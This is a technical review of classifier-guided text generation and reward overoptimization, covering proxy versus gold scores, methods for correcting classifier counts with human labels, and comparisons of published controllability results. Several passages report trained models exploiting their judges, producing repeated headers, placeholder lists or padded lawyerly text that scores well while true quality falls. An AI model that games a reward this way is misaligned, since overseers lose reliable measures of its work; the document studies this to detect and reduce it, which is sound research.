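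Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Despite their difference in size, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL.

A gold model is correct by construction because its labels define which answers are better. The proxies are imperfect copies of it, so any disagreement is the proxy's error. In a test of controlled text generation, the held-out classifier didn't label the guide's training data and has errors of its own. Its score could fall because stronger guidance produced unusual text that it misjudges, or keep rising because it shares the guide's errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out mismatches between labels and what people want, and that correlations between reward models might make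 the results differ in real use.

Bai and colleagues' experiment with two halves of a preference dataset had no gold model, so neither score could be taken as the true one. The widening gap between the scores shows that some of the gain depended on one half of the data, but biases common to both halves could have inflated both scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve with a scorer that hadn't supplied the preference labels. It examined methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

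### Proxy and gold scores in 2026

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when language models did both the guiding and the scoring. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o mini checked 16 answers against a list of criteria, and training reinforced the answers that met more criteria than average. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark.

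Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Both judges applied the same criteria to the same answers, so different label definitions can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias could shift a judge's curve but not bend it downward. A bias that changes with the text could bend it, so they looked at individual criteria. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected 41.5% of all graded criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Late answers also consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. These results make overfitting the most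 likely explanation, although no people labelled the answers.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions with a much cruder guide, a score based on counts of citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. The average training score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of outputs with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

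The model may not have become worse at legal reasoning. Its outputs were limited to 256 tokens and were supposed to end with the answer. As they grew longer, they hit the limit, and many may have been cut off before the answer. Among the roughly 35 outputs that contained an answer, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. Although it comes from a single training run, the result still illustrates the danger of a score with obvious gaps.

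Sahoo and Shenk also checked three early points in training, using 84 questions. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 44.0% to 33.3%, with no initial improvement, while the logged KL never exceeded 0.00725. If that KL were measured over whole answers, accuracy could differ from the starting model's by at most 6 points. The logged KL is therefore probably an average per token, or else part of the fall is noise. A sweep over guidance strengths needs the KL summed over each text.

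The experiment also included a diagnostic score meant to detect text that only looks lawyerly. This score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed, because it depended mostly on length, which the training score also rewarded. A check that relies on the same main feature as the guiding classifier will saturate along with it.

### When the held-out gain stalls

The simplest response is to stop at the strength where the held-out score peaks. In the medical experiment, stopping near step 240 would have kept a score of 31.2%, compared with an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On the science questions, the difference was 17 points. The highest point on a noisy curve overstates the true peak a little, so if several settings score about the same, the one with the weakest guidance is a sensible choice.

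Penalizing distance from the base model may do little more than early stopping does. Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalties and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, while the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The small KL penalty in Sahoo and Shenk's run didn't prevent the collapse.

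Requiring two guiding classifiers to agree can remove many false positives. In the filtering example where 5% of texts have the attribute, one classifier with a 10% false positive rate leaves a collection in which 32% have it. If a second classifier with the same error rates must also accept each text, the share rises to 81% if their errors are independent, but only to 46% if the second shares half of the first one's false positives. This method requires running more models, and it fails where all the guiding classifiers share a weakness, as they probably did for very short summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

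Yang and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit without extra models. At each training step, they removed a random share of the criteria from the score, using the same selection for all 16 answers to a question. On average, this changes only the scale of the reward, which the training method cancels out. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways.

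The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, with the best score without dropout at any step for comparison.

| Questions | Model size | Best score, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
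| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than either late score with dropout, so stopping at the right time would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout's advantage is that it doesn't need the expensive judge to decide when to stop. On the medical questions, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria gave late scores above the baseline, while dropping 60% gave a late score slightly below it.

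Most of these figures come from a single training run, and scores varied a lot in the one setting that was repeated. With half the criteria dropped, the 4B medical model scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains, which are at most 3 points, could therefore be due to chance. The largest science gains are less likely to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together as a block. If three criteria all reward the same thing, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes all three 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them 50% of the time. Blocks scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the reported comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from the repeated setting, where the other pair of runs favored independent dropout by 1.1 points.

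An attribute classifier usually has no list of criteria to drop. The nearest equivalent would be to keep a pool of guiding classifiers and use a random subset at each step, but Yang and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

**Retraining on guided text.** New labels on the guided texts can correct the errors that guidance has just found. The labels should come from people or another independent source, because assuming that each text has the requested attribute would teach the guide to approve its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If k rounds of training with a fresh reward model each time cover a total distance d, the gold score is higher than in a single run by

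β · d · log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one run covering a distance of 4 ends with a gold score of 1.23. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 1 end with a gold score of 4. The second figure is optimistic, because it assumes every round is as effective as the first, and the formula breaks down at short distances. Retraining also doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

Invariant training can also make the guide rely less on shortcuts. Zheng and colleagues needed groups of comments in which different shortcuts hold, but didn't know what the shortcuts were. One of their solutions was to train a classifier on comments with the words scrambled, or on information about the comment without its text. If meaning depends on word order, this classifier can only predict toxicity from something other than the comment's meaning. They grouped comments by its predictions and penalised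 the main classifier for performing unevenly across the groups.

The benefit was small and depended on having labelled GPT-3 text to tune the penalty. With that text, the best F1 score on the template prompts was 0.22, compared with 0.14 for ordinary training. The version that scored 0.22 simply grouped comments by how many identities they mentioned. A version that used information about the comments gave more accurate probabilities, with an average calibration error of 0.21 instead of 0.32. There was no significant gain on the web continuations, and the effect under strong guidance is unknown.

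Several of these remedies use the held-out classifier to decide when to stop, to serve as an additional guide, or to label new training data for the guides. The final score then needs to come from a classifier that played no part in those choices. For example, Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of criteria, but they based that range on the same judge that measured the improvement. A third judge would give a fairer estimate of the improvement at the chosen rate.

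## Checking disagreement against human labels

When the guiding classifier's score rises and the held-out classifier's score doesn't, human labels can show which classifier is wrong about the guided text. Two classifiers can disagree by 20 points even on text produced without any classifier, so a gap between them doesn't by itself show overfitting.

### Disagreement without any guidance

Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, measured this kind of disagreement in stories generated by ordinary prompting. They asked three language models for 10,000 stories each. Every prompt gave a title and a positive, neutral or negative sentiment, and asked for fewer than five sentences. Three classifiers then checked every story for the requested sentiment: a small model distilled from BERT, a prompted Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-5. Two computational linguists labelled 100 stories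 from each generator and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Generator | People (100 stories) | Distilled model | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 74.6% |

With 10,000 stories per figure, chance accounts for about 1 point, so the 19-point spread in the top row comes from the classifiers. All three gave lower figures than the human labelers did for every generator. The distilled model also ranked Llama-2-7B above Llama-3.3-70B. The probability that Llama-3.3-70B is better is practically zero when calculated from the distilled model's counts alone, but 85% when calculated from the human labels.

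### Correcting a classifier's count

As the first section showed, a classifier's measured control accuracy m depends on the true control rate r and the classifier's two rates:

m = TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Both rates come from the human labels for Llama-3.3-70B. Of the 100 labelled stories, 87 had the requested sentiment and 13 didn't.

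| Classifier | Successes it recognised | Failures it accepted | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 60 of 87 | 0 of 13 | 60.9% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72 of 87 | 0 of 13 | 72.0% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 75 of 87 | 0 of 13 | 79.7% | 92% |

The spread shrinks from 19 points to about 5. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because all three corrections use the same 100 human labels. With no false positives, the corrected rate is 87% times the classifier's acceptance rate on all the stories, divided by its acceptance rate on the labelled ones. GPT-5 accepted 75% of the labelled stories but 79.7% of the full set, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly harder than average, so the correction raises the estimate above 87%.

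Thirteen failures are also too few to establish that a false positive rate is zero. A classifier with a 20% false positive rate would still reject all 13 about once in 18 tries. If the distilled model's true rate were 20%, its corrected figure would be 84% instead of 88%.

The correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close together, because it divides by their difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this difference J, after a standard index of test quality. A 2-point error in the measured rate becomes a 2.3-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.86, as it is for GPT-5 here, and a 20-point error when J is 0.1.

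### The Bayesian version

The simple formula treats the estimated error rates as exact. Saaro and colleagues instead use Bayesian classify and count, which treats r, TPR and FPR as three unknowns and estimates them together. It describes each unknown by a Beta distribution, the usual way to express uncertainty about a proportion. After s successes and f failures, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). For GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, the model is

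r ~ Beta(88, 14)

TPR ~ Beta(76, 13)

FPR ~ Beta(1, 14)

accepted texts ~ Binomial(9,900, TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r))

The last line covers the 9,900 stories without human labels. A simulation draws many combinations of the three unknowns, favouring those that make the observed number of accepted texts likely. The spread of the resulting values of r gives the interval.

The human labels alone give a 95% interval of about 79% to 92%. The variances Saaro and colleagues report imply intervals of roughly 80% to 92% after adding the distilled model's 9,900 labels, 81% to 91% with Llama 3.2's, and 84% to 93% with GPT-5's. GPT-5's uncorrected count gives a much narrower interval, 79% to 81%, but it is probably too low.

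Thousands of classifier labels therefore add surprisingly little. Saaro and colleagues calculate how many extra human labels would reduce the uncertainty by the same amount. For these stories, GPT-5's 9,900 labels were equivalent to about 104 human ones, and the distilled model's to 28. The main limit is uncertainty about the error rates, which more human labels can reduce but more classifier labels can't. In a simulation with 500 human labels, GPT-5's labels were equivalent to about 480 more. In a parallel experiment on counting animals in generated images, one classifier accepted none of an image generator's 10,000 outputs, though people had accepted 5 of 100. Adding that classifier's labels made the estimate less certain than it was with the human labels alone.

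Fiedler tests a method that needs no simulation, PPI++. It starts from the share of successes in the labelled sample and adjusts it by

λ · (m on all texts − m on the labelled texts)

where λ is approximately r(1 − r) · J / (m(1 − m)). For GPT-5, λ is about 0.5, so the estimate moves from 87% to about 89%, close to the Bayesian answer. When J is near zero, λ is too, and the method falls back on the human labels instead of dividing by a tiny number.

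### Guided and unguided text need separate error rates

A classifier's error rates measured once, on unguided text, may not be suitable for correcting both runs. Saaro and colleagues found that error counts differed between generators and concluded that each generator needs its own labels. Fiedler shows that sharing error rates can make a comparison much worse. Two language-model judges graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The other judge's corrected result put Gemma 22 points behind.

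Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points because J was so low for Gemma 3. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, at about 14 or 15 points.

Guidance makes this problem worse because it steers generation toward text on which the guide's error rates change. In the first section's invented example, the true control rate rises from 50% to 60% while the guide's score rises from 50% to 90%. On unguided text, the guide's TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.1. Correcting the guided score with those rates gives (0.90 − 0.10)/0.80, or 100%, which is further from the true 60% than the raw 90%. Correcting it with the rates on guided text, 1.0 and 0.75, gives (0.90 − 0.75)/0.25, or the correct 60%.

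The same numbers show where the guide's gain came from. Writing 0 for the unguided run and 1 for the guided run,

gain = (TPR₀ − FPR₀)(r₁ − r₀) + r₁(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − r₁)(FPR₁ − FPR₀)

Of the 40 points, 8 come from the improvement in the text, 6 from the guide recognising more of the successes, and 26 from the guide accepting more of the failures. Overfitting shows up mainly as the last of these, a higher false positive rate on guided text.

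The false positive rate can exaggerate the problem if reported alone. A filter keeps only texts that the guide accepts, so the guide's false positive rate on them is 100% even when the filter works well. The last term also accounts for how many failures remain. In the earlier filtering examples, it is 9 points when half of the unfiltered texts had the attribute, and 61 points when only 5% did. After such a filter, J is zero, so no correction can recover r from the guide's score, and the estimate has to come from human labels or the held-out classifier.

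### A labelling plan

In a random sample of the guided text, most human labels go to texts on which the classifiers agree. Sampling more heavily from the texts on which they disagree shows more quickly which classifier is wrong, as long as the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

Suppose that the guide accepts 900 of 1,000 guided texts and the held-out classifier accepts 680. The researcher sorts the texts into four groups, draws texts at random within each group, and has people label 300 in total. These are invented results:

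| Classifiers that accept the text | Texts | Labelled | With the attribute | Texts represented by each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 640 | 100 | 92 | 6.4 |
| Guide only | 260 | 130 | 39 | 2.0 |
| Held-out only | 40 | 30 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 60 | 40 | 4 | 1.5 |

The raw share of successes is 153 of 300, or 51%, which is too low because the sample contains so many disputed texts. Weighting each label by the number of texts it represents gives about 697 successes in 1,000, or 70%. With the same weights, the guiding classifier accepted about 233 of the 303 failures, a false positive rate of 77%, compared with 22% for the held-out classifier. Because only a sample was labelled, the 70% control rate and the guiding classifier's false positive rate each have a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

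The group that both classifiers accept still needs labels, because failures that both classifiers miss appear only there. Here it contains about 51 failures. If the only goal were to estimate the true control rate, about half of the labels should go to this group.

The unguided baseline needs the same procedure, with its own four groups and weights. If the guide's false positive rate on the baseline is 10%, the rise to 77% in the guided run is strong evidence of overfitting. Labellers should see the two runs shuffled together, without the classifiers' predictions, so they can't favour either run.

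When the guide gives a continuous score, the researcher can sample by score range instead. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, sorted text into four ranges of toxicity score. From the lowest range to the highest, they drew 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% of their samples, then reweighted the labels. The method fails when a range is nearly empty. After they combined three ways of reducing toxicity, only three sampled texts scored above 0.75.

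### Separating overfitting from other causes

Several problems can produce the same gap between the guide and the held-out classifier, and they can occur together. Each leaves a different trace.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the guide | The guide's false positive rate is much higher on guided text than on unguided text, and people reject most texts that only the guide accepts. |
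| Domain shift | The classifiers already make many errors on unguided text from the same prompts, or on text from a method that never used the guide. |
| A neutral class | People call most of the disputed texts neutral, and the gap depends on which sentiment the researcher requested. |
| A weak held-out classifier | People accept most texts that only the guide accepts, in both runs. |
| A default label for degraded text | The classifier gives broken text the same label whatever the request was, and perplexity is far above the baseline's. |

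Domain shift is the hardest explanation to separate from overfitting, because guidance can change the type of text, for example by making it longer. The direction of the guiding classifier's errors helps to distinguish the two. A change in style could make the classifier accept more text that lacks the requested attribute or reject more text that has it, while optimisation favours only the first kind of error. If both kinds are more common on guided text, domain shift is probably part of the explanation.

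Some of the shift comes from how researchers cut the text. Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping after a fixed number of tokens can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like an insult. They removed incomplete sentences and used longer texts for the human evaluation, and found that people and the classifier tended to agree more on longer texts.

Human labels can test for a neutral class only if labellers have a neutral option. With that third option, they could have shown whether the Mix and Match gap in the ScoPE experiments came from weakly worded text. Results also need to be reported separately for each requested class, because neutral text may be harder to write. Saaro and colleagues' generators had more trouble with it. In one story that was meant to be neutral, a woman wins the jackpot and "all her financial worries were finally over".

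### Degraded text and default labels

A classifier has to label even gibberish, and it may keep returning the same label. Bing and Shao found that this can make a complete failure look like a partial success. Their test set for unseen combinations of attributes contained only one combination, a negative review of an American restaurant, written in the present tense and in a style the benchmark labels "male". A Llama 3.2 1B generator steered by optimised codes averaged 64% accuracy over the four attributes on this combination, but only 41% on the 39 others, which is about the level of random guessing.

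The text for the single combination was broken, with a perplexity of about 1,181, or 27 times that of text generated from the code of a real review. According to Bing and Shao, the classifiers tend to label broken text negative, male and present tense, and to choose a cuisine other than American. Three of those four defaults matched the request. The gender classifier returned "male" every time in all five training runs, while accuracy on cuisine was below chance. A test set with every combination in equal numbers would have exposed the problem, because a fixed label can't match all of them.

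Their experiment on Yelp reviews is harder to interpret. One sentiment classifier scored the collapsed text at 50.0% and another scored it at 91.6%, and perplexity was 432, compared with 17 for text generated from the codes of real reviews. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the second classifier's tendency to label degraded text positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because its labels matched 83% of the negative requests and all of the positive ones. A classifier that labelled everything positive would score 0% on negative requests and 50% overall, which is the other classifier's total. The broken text probably still contained some words that varied with the requested sentiment. There were no human labels to show whether a reader would recognise any sentiment in it.

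Bing and Shao used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to check 20 texts from each of three methods, all generated with GPT-2. It rated each text for fluency and for three attributes: sentiment, cuisine and tense. The texts from optimised codes matched an average of 0.80 of the three attributes, below the 1.2 expected by chance, and none were rated fluent. Nine were repetition or word salad, and 11 were grammatical but incoherent or off topic. Texts from codes predicted by a small network trained on real reviews matched an average of 2.45 attributes, and all 20 were rated fluent. These results support the claim that the optimised codes failed, but they don't directly test the default-label explanation, because the sample came from the 39 other combinations and a different generator.

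Checking perplexity and skimming the text is enough to catch this kind of failure. Labellers should also have an "unreadable" option separate from "neutral", or they too will have to give unreadable text a default label.

### Toxicity scores and human ratings

Welbl and colleagues made an early, large comparison of automatic and human scores under increasing optimisation. They reduced the toxicity of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters in three ways: removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its output, and steering it with PPLM. They scored the results with the toxicity classifier Perspective. They also used Perspective to choose which training documents to remove, but filtered the output with a separate BERT classifier so that they weren't filtering and scoring with the same one.

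With all three methods together, the chance that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to 1% for harmless prompts, and from 87% to 8% for toxic ones. At least three people rated each of 300 texts per setting. Their average toxicity ratings also fell, broadly in line with Perspective's scores, which means much of the measured improvement was a real drop in toxicity.

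The disagreement was about the texts that still scored highly after the strongest interventions. People judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. Many of these false positives contained identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, compared with 4.1% for the original model.

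The share of flagged texts that are false alarms rises when the attribute becomes rarer, as in the filtering examples, so a rise doesn't prove that the classifier's error rates changed. If a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, cutting toxicity from 5% to 0.2% lowers the share of flagged texts that really are toxic from 83% to 15%. The surge in one identity term suggests that the kind of error changed as well, but the comparison can't show how much each effect contributed.

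When the goal is to avoid toxicity, a search exploits toxic texts that the guide scores as safe, the opposite of the error in most of the earlier examples. Checking only high-scoring texts misses these errors, so a test of detoxification also needs human labels for low-scoring texts. Welbl and colleagues' sample included low-scoring texts, so the fall in average human ratings is the better evidence about overfitting.

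They concluded that lowering the automatic score further might not make the text any less toxic to people. A smaller comparison shows the risk of relying on the score. After the training data had been filtered, tweets in African-American English used as prompts led to a toxic continuation 22% of the time according to Perspective, compared with 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human ratings of 100 texts per group didn't confirm the difference. Average toxicity was 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors about as large as the averages.

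### Errors in the reference labels

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds intervals that account for uncertainty from both the test set and the labelled sample, but explicitly assumes that people agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements.

Human labelers often disagree with each other. Saaro and colleagues' two linguists gave the same labels to 257 of 300 stories before discussion, a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Welbl and colleagues' raters, who labeled toxicity, reached only 0.48 on a similar measure. Their instructions left open whether to count sarcasm, quoted insults, neutral reports of war and half-comprehensible text as toxic.

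Labelling errors matter most when the attribute is rare. Suppose 5% of texts have it and labellers make a mistake on 5% of texts of each kind. Half of the texts they label as having the attribute will lack it, so a perfect classifier would appear to have a true positive rate of only 50%. Having two people label every text and discuss disagreements reduces such errors. After a pilot, writing down how to label borderline cases also helps, as does recording how often labellers disagree in each run. More disagreement about guided text would suggest that guidance produced text with weaker or less clear signs of the attribute.

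Language-model judges are cheaper than people, but they make errors too. Across Saaro and colleagues' three generators, GPT-5 missed 31 of 243 successful stories, or 13%, and accepted 3 of the 51 failures in the published counts, or 6%. Those error rates are low enough for a held-out classifier but too high for a reference standard when the effect of interest is only a few points, especially since the misses alone lowered its count of successes for every generator. A judge can label all the text from both runs while people label a sample from each run to measure the judge's errors on it. Fiedler advises reporting J for each system with an interval, along with the difference in J between systems, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between systems.

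## Reading published controllability scores

Readers usually can't rerun the experiment behind a published control accuracy, but they can check what the score is based on. The table lists questions to ask, in the suggested order.

| Question | What a reader can't conclude without the answer |
|---|---|
| Which classifier produced the score? | That the score is accurate, or comparable with one from another paper |
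| Did that classifier, its training data or a close relative guide the system? | That the text has the attribute, since a high score may only show that the optimisation worked |
| What did the unguided baseline score? | That guidance caused the result |
| Which prompts did the researchers use? | That guidance would also work on prompts that rarely lead to the attribute |
| Did they measure fluency and collect human judgements? | That the text is readable, or that the classifiers don't share an error |

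Guiding includes choosing settings and picking outputs, as well as steering the text.

The published scores for GeDi, Attribute Alignment and DisCup can't be used to rank the systems by how well they control sentiment, because each paper used a different classifier and different prompts. As Lorandi and Belz point out, GeDi's score came from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 (the two-class version of the SST film-review sentences), with prompts from BookCorpus. Attribute Alignment's came from a BERT model trained on IMDb reviews, with the PPLM prompts. DisCup's came from DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from BERT, with prompts from web text.

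### PPLM's classifier and human scores

Readers can answer most of these questions for PPLM's sentiment results. Dathathri and colleagues trained the guiding classifier on the five-class version of SST and scored the output with a separate classifier trained on IMDb. Both datasets contain film reviews, but the 15 prompts are openings such as "The country". Each version of the system generated 90 texts, half meant to be positive and half negative.

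| Version | Human judgement | Held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Best of several ordinary samples | 41.5% | 62.2% |
| Gradient steps | 39.6% | 64.4% |
| Gradient steps and best of several | 73.7% | 78.8% |

From plain GPT-2 to the full method, control accuracy rises by 54 points as judged by people and by 27 as judged by the held-out classifier. The margin of error on the classifier's gain is at least 13 points either way. If PPLM had only exploited errors specific to its guiding classifier, neither figure should have risen much, so the results are good evidence of real control. They don't show how much the guiding classifier's score overstates the improvement, because that score isn't reported.

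The difference between the two gains doesn't measure overfitting either. The held-out classifier has only two classes, so it scores unrelated text at about 50%, whereas people could answer "neither". If the 26.3% of fully guided texts that people didn't credit were all neutral, and a flawless two-class classifier split them evenly, the full method would score 87%, a gain of 37 points instead of 54. Errors by the real classifier could account for the rest of the difference.

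For the human scores, annotators saw texts in pairs and chose the one that better matched the request, or answered "both" or "neither". A mildly positive text could lose to a strongly positive one, so 19.3% may understate how often plain GPT-2 produced the requested sentiment. Full PPLM's score also varied between comparisons. It was 73.7% against PPLM's own simpler versions and 61.1% against a method that reweights next-token probabilities.

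Even a held-out classifier can exaggerate the gap between two systems. CTRL, a language model trained to follow control codes, scored 96.6% on the held-out classifier, 18 points above full PPLM. When people compared 30 pairs directly, CTRL led by only 7 points, 76.7% to 70.0%. The researchers had prompted CTRL for reviews with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0, so its output was probably the kind of text that the classifier handles best.

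The other rival was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for positive text with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The held-out classifier labelled 77.8% of its texts positive, but people judged only 13.3% positive in the main results and 26.7% in the appendix. The paper doesn't explain why the two human figures differ. The model can't have overfitted to the held-out classifier, which wasn't used in training, although the gap between the classifier's score and the human ones resembles proxy overfitting. The gap could reflect errors that the classifier shares with the reward model, or the effect of comparing the texts with PPLM's.

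Human ratings also showed a loss of fluency that perplexity did not. With gradient steps alone, perplexity was 41.8, almost the same as plain GPT-2's 42.1, but the average fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Picking the best of several samples brought the rating back up to 3.29.

### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Lorandi and Belz ran 12 systems themselves to make the scores comparable. They searched an archive of language-processing papers in September 2023 and kept systems with public code and trained models. They added two widely used baselines and two prompted language models, Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B. The systems all date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the study is still a useful test of how much scores depend on the classifier.

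Each system continued up to four sets of prompts: 35 from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 neutral openings from web text, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. It wrote one text for each requested sentiment or topic, and the researchers repeated this with three random seeds. They weighted the averages by the size of each set, so the web openings account for 69% of an average and the PPLM prompts for 0.5%.

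Three classifiers scored each attribute. For sentiment, DistilBERT and T5 had been fine-tuned on SST-2, and DeBERTa on Yelp reviews. These are the control accuracies, in percent:

| System, sentiment | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| LLaMa2 70B, no examples | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
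| Falcon 40B, no examples | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

GeDi beats Prior CTG according to DistilBERT and T5, but trails it by 11 points according to DeBERTa. For topics, all three classifiers had been fine-tuned on AG News:

| System, topic | DistilBERT | BERT | DeBERTa | Average |
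|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 87.0 | 85.6 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| GeDi | 85.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 84.0 |
| PPLM | 68.6 | 65.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| CAT-PAW | 58.3 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| LLaMa2 70B, no examples | 59.2 | 59.9 | 47.6 | 55.6 |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | 50.3 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 45.9 |
| CTRL | 42.2 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

PPLM is far behind Prior CTG and GeDi according to DistilBERT and BERT, and slightly ahead of both according to DeBERTa.

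The study has no human judgements and no unguided baseline. The baseline would be about 50% for sentiment, and 25% for topic if the four topics were equally common. But in the study's list of topics, PPLM and CAT-PAW are matched only to science and technology, the topic on which every system did best, so their topic baseline is unknown and their averages aren't comparable with those of systems tested on all four topics.

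Lorandi and Belz measured both fluency and diversity. CTRL's topic texts had the best fluency score, but that score didn't show how repetitive they were. Only 8.5% of their three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems.

They also tested requests that combined a sentiment and a topic. For these, the counting method matters as much as the classifier. Prior CTG's texts matched the sentiment 85.5% of the time and the topic 64.9%. Papers often report the average of the two, here 75.2%, but only 53.9% of the texts matched both.

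### Why the order changes

GeDi's DeBERTa score may be low partly because this classifier misses many positive texts. On Yelp reviews, it recognised only 72.9% of the positive ones, though 98.0% of the reviews it labelled positive were positive. If the test set had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it recognised 98.5% of the negative ones. If it recognised generated texts at the same rates, even a perfectly controlled system would score only 85.7%.

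The same rates give a prediction for each system. The calculation below treats the average of DistilBERT's and T5's scores as the true control rate for both positive and negative requests.

| System | Average of DistilBERT and T5 | Predicted DeBERTa score | Actual DeBERTa score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 96.3% | 83% | 81.0% |
| Prior CTG | 92.8% | 81% | 92.3% |
| DisCup | 92.7% | 80% | 89.1% |
| LLaMa2 70B, no examples | 91.5% | 80% | 89.3% |

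The prediction fits GeDi but is 9 to 12 points too low for the others. DeBERTa must therefore have recognised their positive texts much better than positive Yelp reviews. Low recall can explain GeDi's drop only if GeDi's positive texts were also harder to recognise than the others', perhaps because of weaker wording or an unfamiliar style. GeDi's scores fit this explanation, since they were almost perfect when negative text was requested but lower and more variable when positive text was requested. Human labels on the positive texts could show whether DeBERTa misclassified them.

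Prior CTG's score is also suspect, because the DeBERTa classifiers come from the researchers who built it. They could have used the sentiment classifier to choose the system's settings, or trained both on similar data. However, Prior CTG's advantage on this classifier looks small. Its DeBERTa score is 0.5 points below its average on the other two classifiers, while DisCup's is 3.6 points below and LLaMa2's is 2.2 below. The advantage could therefore be 2 or 3 points, which is within the variation in LLaMa2's score across seeds and prompt sets. The 11-point gap between GeDi and Prior CTG is mostly due to GeDi's unusually low score.

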